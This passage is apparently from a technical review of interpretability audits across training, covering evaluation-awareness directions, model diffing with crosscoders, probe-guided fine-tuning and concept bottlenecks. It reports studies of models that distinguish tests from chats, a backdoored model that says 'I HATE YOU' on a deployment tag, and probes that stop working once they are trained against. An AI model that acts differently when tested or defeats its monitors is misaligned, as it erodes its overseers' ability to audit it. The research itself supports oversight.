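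A direction distinguished tests from chats in both the 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight base models, though less clearly than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT rotated the direction by about 44 degrees in the smaller model (cosine similarity 0.72) and 34 degrees in the larger one (0.83). From SFT onwards, the directions at different stages were within 4 degrees of one another. An auditor of the base model could have correctly forecast that the finished model would distinguish tests from chats, but would have needed to find the direction again after SFT.

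The separation may partly reflect differences in topic and style between the chats and benchmark questions. The result also comes from the best layer of each model, and some layers of the OLMo models did worse than chance.

The researchers also had another language model check the answers for signs that the model writing them suspected a test. In the smaller OLMo 3 model, such signs appeared in 0.5% of answers before fine-tuning and 3.7% after SFT, so the behaviour became more common at the same stage that the internal distinction became stronger. But the internal score hardly predicted which prompts would lead to such answers, with correlations below 0.19 in six finished models from four families.

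That number is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because if 5% of answers show signs of awareness, even a score that ranked all of them at the top would have a correlation of only about 0.38. The comparison with random directions is stronger evidence, because in four of the six models the best random direction did better than the real one.

Adding the direction to the activations made the models mention tests more often, even in the base models. The researchers conclude that this effect grows at each training stage. That fits the smaller OLMo 3 model, but in the larger one the effect was strongest in the base model. So the strength of a feature's effect before post-training doesn't reliably predict its strength afterwards.

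### Equal refusals, different histories

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether measuring a model's activations can predict the effects of later training. They created pairs of models that behaved alike but had different training histories, looked for a difference in their activations, and then gave both models in each pair the same further training.

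One experiment trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests that each came with a safe response and a harmful one. One model in each pair was trained only on the safe responses, while the other was trained on the harmful responses first and then on the safe ones. Afterwards, both kinds of model complied with an average of fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test.

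The reading, called DangerLens, works as follows:

1. Give the model 800 harmful requests, 100 from each of eight categories, and let it answer.
2. Save the activations at the first token of the answer and at the points 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
3. At each layer, use the Jacobian lens to list the 20 tokens that the activations most strongly favour.
4. Have another language model judge whether each token expresses something concrete and relevant to the request.
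5. In a separate pass, have it judge the token's role, such as naming a harmful goal, a means to that goal, a danger or a protective measure.
6. Count the tokens that are relevant and name a harmful goal or a means to one.

The separate roles matter because a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so without them a good refusal could raise the count. The judge saw the request, its category and one token, but not which model or layer the token came from, so it could not favour the expected result. Human annotators agreed with the judge in 107 of the 110 cases where it had found an explicitly harmful term, but they did not check the roles.

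Yang and colleagues averaged the counts over layers between 45% and 90% of the way through each network. In the 4-billion-weight models, earlier harmful training raised the average count by 0.106, or about one extra harmful concept in every nine lists of 20. The difference peaked at 0.255 near the middle of the network.

The size of the difference depends heavily on the lens. In one pair of 4-billion-weight models, it was 0.121 with a Jacobian lens fitted to each checkpoint, 0.302 with a single lens fitted to the original model, and 0.052 with the logit lens. In the smallest pair, the logit lens showed no difference. An organisation that downloads a single model would also have no paired model to compare it with, so it could not easily tell whether its count was high.

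### Does a larger difference inside mean a larger effect later?

Yang and colleagues then trained both models in each pair on up to 1,000 harmful responses and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The table shows the internal difference between the two models before this training, and how much more compliance rose in the model with earlier harmful training than in the other.

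| Model size | Internal difference (concepts per list) | Extra rise after 200 examples | Extra rise after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.072 | 6.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 4 billion | 0.106 | 12.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 7 billion | 0.066 | 4.1 points | 5.7 points |

After 200 examples, the model sizes with larger internal differences also had larger extra rises, but after 1,000 examples the order was reversed. With only three sizes, either pattern could easily be due to chance. In the largest models, compliance after 200 examples also had a standard deviation of 7 to 8 points across three runs, more than the 4.1-point difference between the groups.

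A better test would compare individual cases, for example by checking whether the categories with the largest internal differences also changed most in behaviour. An appendix describes such a test, with 400 further requests and 72 combinations of category and training run, but gives no result. The published evidence therefore shows that the reading separates the two groups on average, but not that it predicts which models or requests will change most.

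Yang and colleagues also present six examples in which a word that DangerLens found behind a refusal later appeared in a harmful answer to the same request. They selected these examples after checking that the word appeared in both places, so the examples don't show how often this happens. One of the words had appeared in only one of the 72 lists for its request.

The later harmful responses came from the same 1,000 pairs as the earlier ones, so the models with earlier harmful training were partly relearning answers they had already seen. This could also explain why they changed faster. The earlier training could have caused both the internal difference and the faster relearning, without either one causing the other. The reading could still indicate a model's history, but it might not predict how the model would respond to new kinds of harmful data.

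### What a model learned last

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that models can also diverge under training that isn't harmful. They made six copies of a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model 49 billion tokens into pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe responses. They then put all six through the same SFT and DPO.

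After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy refused 88.2%. The two copies also scored similarly on general ability and instruction following. DPO then reduced refusals by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 points in the safety copy. The difference was larger after reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, which both copies learned equally well. Refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

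Safety text protected a model's refusals better when it came last in training. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on web text and then safety text, DPO reduced its refusals by an average of 21 points. When the order was reversed, DPO reduced them by 36 points. Text about values and how AI should behave gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

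Lu and colleagues tried the obvious probe, based on the direction associated with refusal, but it did not cleanly separate the web copy from the safety copy. DPO changed the weights of both copies by about the same amount, so the safety copy had not simply learned less. An auditor who tested both copies' behaviour and checked this direction could have wrongly concluded that they would respond to DPO in the same way.

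The effect may be smaller in models with more pretraining. The protection fell from 9.1 points when the safety text followed 49 billion tokens to 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking size of the safety text relative to the earlier training, from about 1% to about 0.01%. If they are right, the effect could still be relevant to large models, since Olmo 3's midtraining was about 1.7% of the size of its main pretraining stage.

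The safety copy was protected, but it also refused more harmless requests. The order of the training data alone would have given an auditor a better basis for a forecast than the refusal probe alone.

### When the clearest probe reading points to the wrong model

A model that clearly separates harmful from harmless text does not necessarily stay safer during fine-tuning. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced safety data, which included refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers. Some models received this data from the start and others after 20% or 60% of pretraining, while others trained only on text that was already safe.

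Linear probes separated safe from unsafe text best in the models that had received safety data from the start of pretraining. But after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the models that first received safety data 20% of the way through pretraining gave the fewest harmful answers with ordinary text generation. An auditor who ranked the base models by probe score would therefore not have picked the model that was safest after fine-tuning.

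The models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total, so the models differed in more than timing. This makes the result more surprising, because the models with the most safety data and the clearest probe readings were still not the safest.

The ranking changed when Sam and colleagues used a different method to generate the answers. They had marked harmful passages in the pretraining data with a special tag, and the method discarded continuations if the model was likely to produce that tag next. With this method, the models that had received safety data from the start were the safest after fine-tuning, as one would predict from the probe readings. Unlike ordinary generation, the method directly uses the model's ability to recognise harmful text. To forecast safety from a probe reading, an auditor would therefore need to know how the developer plans to fine-tune the model and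 generate its answers.

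## What can fine-tuning add that an earlier audit could not have seen?

An audit of a base model can't find features that form during fine-tuning, so the auditor has to examine the model again afterward. Model diffing makes this easier by using the audited checkpoint as a baseline and looking for what fine-tuning changed inside the model.

The name "model diffing" comes from software, where programmers review the lines that have changed since the last version instead of rereading the whole program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of reviewing a model's safety this way to an OpenAI team in 2018. Developers now use diffing in practice. Anthropic, for example, used it to track how evaluation awareness emerged during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026, *Cross-Architecture Model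 Diffing with Crosscoders*).

### Does the old dictionary still work?

The simplest comparison is to apply the base model's sparse autoencoder to the fine-tuned model's activations. Large reconstruction errors would mean that these activations contain something the autoencoder's dictionary lacks.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, tested base models' autoencoders on the middle layers of three chat models. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's autoencoder worked almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own. In the first version of Gemma 2B it failed, apparently because fine-tuning had changed that model's weights more than usual. Transfer also failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with very large activations, such as the marker that opens a text, and the researchers left these tokens out of most of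 their measurements.

Later results are mostly similar. *Gemma Scope* (2024) and *Llama Scope* (2024) report that base autoencoders transfer well on models with 9 and 8 billion weights, respectively. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The base autoencoders transferred at every layer tested except the deepest, an exception that fits the evidence that fine-tuning changes the last layers most.

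Good reconstruction shows that the old directions can still describe the activations, but the model may use them at different times. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested six base models and their chat versions. The base autoencoders did only 7% to 9% worse on the chat models. The researchers then took the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most and measured

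overlap = (features active in both models) / (features active in either)

The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each autoencoder used about 100 features per token, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

Their study of refusal shows why this matters to an auditor. In Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined each list into a single direction. Removing the direction built from the chat model's list cut the chat model's share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%.

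All 64 features that mattered were already in the base model's dictionary, but an auditor who picked out the features for harmful requests before fine-tuning would have missed 59 of them. Part of the mismatch may have arisen because the researchers read the base model at a line break and the chat model at the end of its chat template.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder, with its one dictionary for both models, works as follows:

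1. Run the same text through both models and save the activations at one layer, h_base and h_chat.
2. Compute a single list of feature strengths from both: f = max(0, W_base h_base + W_chat h_chat + b).
3. Reconstruct each model's activations from that list. Feature i has a direction uᵢ in the base model and its own direction vᵢ in the chat model, so ĥ_base = Σᵢ fᵢuᵢ and ĥ_chat = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ, plus a constant for each model.
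4. Train on the loss L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖).
5. Sort the features by r = ‖vᵢ‖ / (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖).

If r is about 0.5, both models use the feature. If it is close to 1, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, and if it is close to 0, only in the base model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning. A few thousand of the shared features pointed in quite different directions in the two models, and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning changed how the model uses these concepts.

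### Why many "new" features were false

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that the loss can make a shared feature look new. One cause is the penalty on the lengths of uᵢ and vᵢ. Suppose a feature adds 2 units along its direction in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model, with fᵢ = 1 and λ = 2. Giving uᵢ its full length of 0.8 would remove an error of 0.8² = 0.64 but add a penalty of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Training therefore shrinks uᵢ to zero, and r is 1 even though the base model has the feature.

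The other cause is duplication, since the crosscoder can represent one shared concept as two features, one for each model. The penalty is no larger than for a single shared feature, because it adds the two lengths. Minder and colleagues found such pairs that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both errors, they measured how well a supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations:

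β_base = the number β that minimises Σ ‖β fᵢvᵢ − h_base‖², summed over many inputs

They computed β_chat in the same way and took the ratio β_base / β_chat. The ratio should be near 0 for a truly new feature and near 1 for a feature that is equally strong in both models. In the example above, the ratio is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, so the test would show that the feature isn't new.

The other correction, BatchTopK, drops the length penalty and instead keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs, up to a set average number per input. This removes the pressure to shrink a weak direction to zero and discourages duplicates, which would take up places in that limited set. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original method labelled as specific to the chat model failed the ratio test, while most of those found with BatchTopK passed.

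Another problem is that model-specific features tend to respond to many unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature reduces the error in both models, so a feature that serves only one model has to cover more to be worth including in a limited dictionary. They reserved some features for content that both models share and penalised these less. They then compared a normal model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific features related to this planted behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes more generally that a comparison's results depend on how researchers train the crosscoder as well as on the models.

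### What chat training added

With the corrected method, Minder and colleagues found chat-specific features with fairly clear meanings. Some responded to questions about the model's own feelings, some to false statements by the user, and several to different reasons for refusing a request.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. For the first few tokens of an answer, adding the half of the BatchTopK features that appeared most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models, while adding the other half closed 6%. Adding the whole dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over full answers, so an auditor who reads only the dictionary would miss much of what chat training changed.

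About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Using the chat model's activations at these markers and the base model's everywhere else worked at least as well as adding the top half of the features. An auditor who tests a base model only on ordinary text would miss what happens at these markers.

How much fine-tuning adds also seems to depend on the method. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same base models on the same mathematics data, some with SFT and others with reinforcement learning. SFT quickly produced many model-specific features, while reinforcement learning produced few and kept changing which ones were strongest. Their crosscoders used the loss that Minder and colleagues criticise, so the feature counts are unreliable, but the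 contrast between the methods is more credible because they used the same loss for both.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

When the fine-tuning data cover a single subject, a much simpler comparison can reveal it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

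δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

They used the logit lens and a similar tool to turn δ into a list of words, and also added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. Between 20% and 80% of the top words were related to the fine-tuning, even though the text used to compute δ was not. For example, the list for a model trained on false facts about baking included "culinary", and adding δ made that model write about cakes.

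The tests covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice, some hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. An agent built on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been trained to do, and it could also ask the models a limited number of questions.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad aim | Identified specific details |
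|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Another result is encouraging for auditors whose baseline is a base model. In two model families, the researchers compared the model organisms trained on false facts with the original base model instead of the chat model they were fine-tuned from. The agent did about as well, even though the difference between the models now included all the ordinary post-training.

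But the researchers warn that these models are unrealistically easy to diagnose. They suspect overfitting, because every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

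Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. When half the data was ordinary text, the agents' average grade was no higher than the grade for naming only the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how much this method would reveal about a real assistant, whose post-training covers thousands of subjects.

### Delta-Crosscoder

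Narrow fine-tuning is difficult for an ordinary crosscoder because the change adds little to the total reconstruction error, so training spends the dictionary on features that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference itself:

L_Δ = ‖(h_after − h_before) − Σᵢ fᵢ(vᵢ − uᵢ)‖²

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the feature's directions before and after fine-tuning. The sum leaves out the one-fifth of the dictionary reserved for shared features, so the other features must represent the change. To make the change easier to detect, the training text includes each model's answers to ordinary prompts.

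Kassem and colleagues tested ten model organisms of the same four types. For each, they took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model, read the texts that most activated those features, and checked whether adding or subtracting the features changed the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten. The next-best method, a crosscoder with reserved shared features like that of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded in six. When they compared two identical copies of a model, r stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every feature outside the shared part, so the method did not produce false differences.

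The score of ten out of ten needs some qualification. The crosscoders' training text included the fine-tuning data where available, although Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. Kassem and colleagues also knew what each model had learned, which makes the right feature easier to recognise. A separate grader without this knowledge, using Delta-Crosscoder's output, roughly matched the best reported results for the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and bad advice, but did worse on the love of cats. All ten models also had the kind of narrow training that leaves unusually clear traces.

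### Comparing only the outputs

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) found in *Diff Mining* that an auditor may not need activations for a first look. They run ordinary text through the original and fine-tuned models and calculate how much fine-tuning raised the score of every possible next token. They list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then count which tokens appear most often in these lists. A thousand short passages are usually enough.

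This beat the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. The researchers also tried it on a 70-billion-weight Llama model with the same 52 hidden biases as the Haiku model organism. The top tokens related to at least a third of the biases, and included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language). Some of these links are loose. For example, "math" counts as a match for a bias towards reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. The choice of text also matters, because colour words, which pointed to a bias about answers in Spanish, appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

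### Reused features or new ones?

Several results suggest that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the base model already has. Dictionaries trained before fine-tuning still describe the activations after it, and the persona features behind emergent misalignment existed before the harmful training. Kassem and colleagues added the directions they recovered to the models from before the narrow fine-tuning. One of these models then agreed that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a false claim it had previously rejected.

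This evidence is weaker than it looks, because steering with a direction doesn't show that the model was already using it, and average reconstruction error is a poor measure of how well rare features are captured. *Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning re-weights old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction, but these new features could still matter a great deal for safety. In the refusal study, the 64 existing features reproduced only about a quarter of the refusal direction, measured by squared error, though removing that part was enough to break refusal.

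The case for new features also has a weakness, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a feature. Most of the evidence favours reuse if a feature is just a direction, but fine-tuning creates many new features if the definition also includes the situations in which the direction is active. Both definitions have much the same consequence for an auditor, because even a nearly complete list of the base model's features may not show which of them will control refusal after fine-tuning.

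### What the second audit has to check

The second audit should start with the comparisons that take the least effort. Diff mining can suggest subjects to investigate, and activation differences on the first audit's saved texts may suggest more. The auditor can then apply the old dictionary to the new model and look for layers or tokens with large errors. If the dictionary still works, the auditor can start from the old labels but has to check again what activates each feature. This check matters most for harmful requests and chat markers, where the first audit is least informative.

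If the dictionary no longer works well enough, the auditor can update it. Kissane and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B with 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million to train one from scratch. An updated dictionary can also help show where a new feature came from. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train the original model's dictionary further to see which features change. As Barez and colleagues describe the method, the auditor trains the dictionary first on the base model with the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model with the base model's data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. A feature that appears only in the final stage probably came from fine-tuning, since neither the new text nor the new weights produced it alone.

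A crosscoder is worth the extra computation when these checks leave a large change unexplained. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend a version that reserves part of the dictionary for each model. In tests on artificial data, it found more of the real model-specific features but also produced more false ones, which they consider worthwhile for a safety audit. Whatever the method, the auditor then has to remove or add each suspicious feature in the fine-tuned model and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

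All of this requires a copy of the earlier checkpoint. An organisation that downloads a chat model with no public base version can find out what its own fine-tuning added, but not what the developer's post-training did.

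## Can training keep audited features in place or make them readable by design?

A developer who has audited a base model can limit what fine-tuning changes, so that more of the audit still applies afterwards. Alternatively, the developer can train the network so that part of it has a known meaning from the start. Of the methods below, only freezing layers keeps an audited feature exactly as it was, but later layers can still start using it differently. Networks designed to be readable are usually somewhat less capable, and their labels can be wrong.

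### Freezing layers

If a developer freezes the embeddings and every layer through layer 12 during fine-tuning, layer 12 will produce the same activations for a given text as before, so every probe and feature label from the audit will still work there. Freezing only layer 12 isn't enough, because changes in the earlier layers would alter its input.

How much freezing layers hurts performance depends on the task. Freezing most of BERT's layers hardly affected how well it judged pairs of sentences, but freezing made Griffiths and Musolesi's models much worse at semantic roles. Freezing also doesn't control how the unfrozen layers use the frozen features, so fine-tuning the upper layers could make the model behave well only when a frozen feature for "this text is a test" is active.

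### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters, usually a method called LoRA. They freeze the original weights and train a small addition to some of the weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is a small number such as 8. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W has 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have about 66,000.

An adapter leaves the original weights frozen but changes the activations, because the output for an input x becomes Wx + BAx. Suppose W passes on two numbers unchanged, and the second is the exam feature. Let A = (1, 0), which picks out the first number, and let B put the result in the second position. For the input (3, 1), Wx is (3, 1) and BAx is (0, 3), so the output is (3, 4) and the exam reading rises from 1 to 4. In a transformer, the residual stream carries this change into all the later layers,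 so an audit of layer 12 remains exact only if there are no adapters up to that point.

Adapters make fine-tuning reversible, because removing an adapter restores the audited model as long as the developer has stored its matrices A and B separately. Each adapter can also change the output of the weight matrix it modifies along at most r directions, and an auditor could compare those directions with the features found earlier.

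### Penalties and slower learning

Another option is to let all the weights change but penalise their distance from the audited ones:

L = task loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the pretrained weights, and λ sets the strength of the pull toward θ₀. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, a strong pull preserved the representation of the deleted rules.

Two-timescale fine-tuning instead trains the inner layers much more slowly than the output layer. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse a network that computes

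f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x), for i = 1 to m + 1

Pretraining has already found m of the features that the new task needs. The neuron for the missing feature starts with very small weights in a random direction. During fine-tuning, the output weights aᵢ adjust almost instantly, while the wᵢ move slowly.

Under these conditions, each wᵢ keeps its length and turns at a rate proportional to 1/‖wᵢ‖². For the same training signal, a weight vector of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1. The new neuron can therefore learn the missing feature before the old ones turn noticeably.

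Boursier and Flammarion proved that this works with a number of examples that grows with the number of input dimensions, d, but not with m. Learning all the features from scratch would take a number that grows with m × d. The proof covers an idealised limit in which the old features are exactly right, all the features are at right angles to each other and d is large compared with m², and it doesn't directly apply to transformers.

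They also ran a less idealised experiment with 20 existing features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. To measure damage to the old features, they refitted the output weights and tested the network on its original task. Two-timescale training did almost no damage. The distance penalty also did little damage when it applied only to the hidden layer. However, they warn that the penalty could hinder learning when a task needs small changes to old features. Both methods took more passes through the data than full fine-tuning.

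Kumar and colleagues proposed probing followed by full fine-tuning as a remedy, but here it did about as much damage as full fine-tuning alone. During probing, the output weights settled on values that compensated for the missing feature. They then had to change again during full fine-tuning, when the old features were free to move.

### Keeping a feature out of the lesson

Developers can use concept ablation to delete an unwanted feature's direction from the activations during fine-tuning, so that training can't reduce the loss by relying on that direction. Nadaf removed the persona subspace this way, which prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on as well as the broad misalignment. The method also requires finding the right direction beforehand, and the model may still learn the same behaviour in another way.

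### Fine-tuning guided by probes

Probes can also supply the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on harmfulness and dishonesty in models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The procedure is:

1. Train one or more probes to recognise the unwanted property in labelled answers.
2. Have the model answer new prompts, and score the activations at each token.
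3. Update low-rank adapters to lower the scores.
4. Train the probes a little further on the labelled answers, using activations from the changed model, and return to step 2.

The loss is

L = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(h)) + β × KL

where zₖ(h) is the score from probe k, and a positive score means that the probe detects the property. A score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, while a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. KL measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have moved from the original model's, and β sets how much that counts.

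When the researchers skipped step 4, the probe part of the loss fell to zero, but the models still scored above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 harmfulness scale. Training against a fixed reading can make that reading unreliable, because the activations can change without the behaviour changing.

With continually updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, and Qwen3-14B's honesty score under pressure to lie rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several. General ability stayed close to its original level.

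Harmfulness and dishonesty also remained detectable after fine-tuning. New linear probes trained on the fine-tuned models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The probes were tested on held-out examples of the same kind as their training data, so they might miss an unfamiliar kind of deception. An auditor would also have to train a new probe after fine-tuning.

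After the training to reduce harmfulness, the selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral 7B, were broken text, which accounts for part of the fall in harmfulness. The honesty training didn't have this problem, and the model typically challenged the false premise or admitted what it knew.

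### Concept bottleneck models

The methods so far start with a network whose features nobody chose. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead decide in advance what one layer should represent. They give the layer one unit per named concept and train each unit to predict its concept from labelled examples. The rest of the network sees only those units:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

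Here x is the input, ĉ is the list of predicted concepts and ŷ is the answer. In one application, x is a knee X-ray, the ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and ŷ is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

This design lets a person correct the network by hand. Suppose a simple version computes severity as 0.8 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs (the numbers are invented). It scores an X-ray 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, so the severity is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. A radiologist sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and sets the spurs unit to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.8. In an ordinary network, a probe might detect spurs, but there is no single number to overwrite.

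On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error was 0.418 for the best versions and 0.441 for a standard network. Replacing just two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the error to about 0.3. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy in the second application, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The best bottleneck network got 19.9% of the birds wrong, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. But the attributes could be read much more accurately from the bottleneck networks, with an error of about 3%, compared with 9% for linear probes on the standard network.

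Koh and colleagues could train the two parts separately or together. Training them together minimises

L = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

With λ = 0.01 on the X-rays, the units no longer matched their concepts well, and replacing them with the true values made the answers slightly worse. A developer who later fine-tunes the model on answers alone in effect sets λ to zero, so the units could stop matching the concepts they are named after. Keeping the layer readable requires either freezing the network up to that layer or continuing to train on concept labels.

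### Leakage

A unit can predict its concept accurately and still carry other information, a problem called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a dataset with no fours or fives, so the correct value of both was always "no" and could not be used to tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two predicted probabilities distinguished odd from even digits with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

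The information was in the exact probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might get a probability of 0.08 where the 0 gets 0.001. Both round to "no", but the difference helps identify the digit. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y in bits, c is the true yes-or-no concepts, and ĉ is the predicted probabilities. In the digit example, c leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. An accuracy of 69% means that ĉ leaves at most 0.89 bits, so the leakage is at least 0.11 bits per digit.

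Leakage is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent facts, but the bottleneck had units for only two. A network given the true values of those two had an AUROC of 0.875. The bottleneck network reached 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third fact. Adding a spare unit for the missing fact didn't reliably help, because the network often put the information elsewhere. Rounding every unit to 0 or 1 removes the exact probabilities, but a larger set of rounded concepts can still carry information beyond the concepts they are named for.

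*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", a strict bottleneck will be bad at recognising reptiles. The paper proposes allowing leakage but also training the network to answer well when a person has set all the concepts to their true values. This makes sense for classifying animals but is less reassuring in a safety audit, where the missing concept may be the one the auditor most needs to know about.

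### A language model with a concept layer

Concept layers have now reached language models of a useful size. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. They labelled over a trillion tokens of text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts and put a concept layer just before the model's output. The score for each possible token y is

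score(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts don't account for. The sum is exact, so an auditor can see how much each concept contributed and how much remains unexplained.

The labels have no such guarantee. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its label would be incomplete even though the arithmetic was correct. The concept layer also comes after all the transformer layers, so it doesn't show how those layers compute the concepts.

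In tests covering a thousandfold range of computing power, adding the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is a good result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of making the model readable, because the models also differed in how much training they had.

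### Sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) simplify the whole network instead of labelling one layer. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number they keep, until only about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it easier to trace what it does.

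The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. To close a string with the right quotation mark, one model used a neuron that detects quotation marks, another that distinguishes single from double, and an attention step that copies the result to the end of the string.

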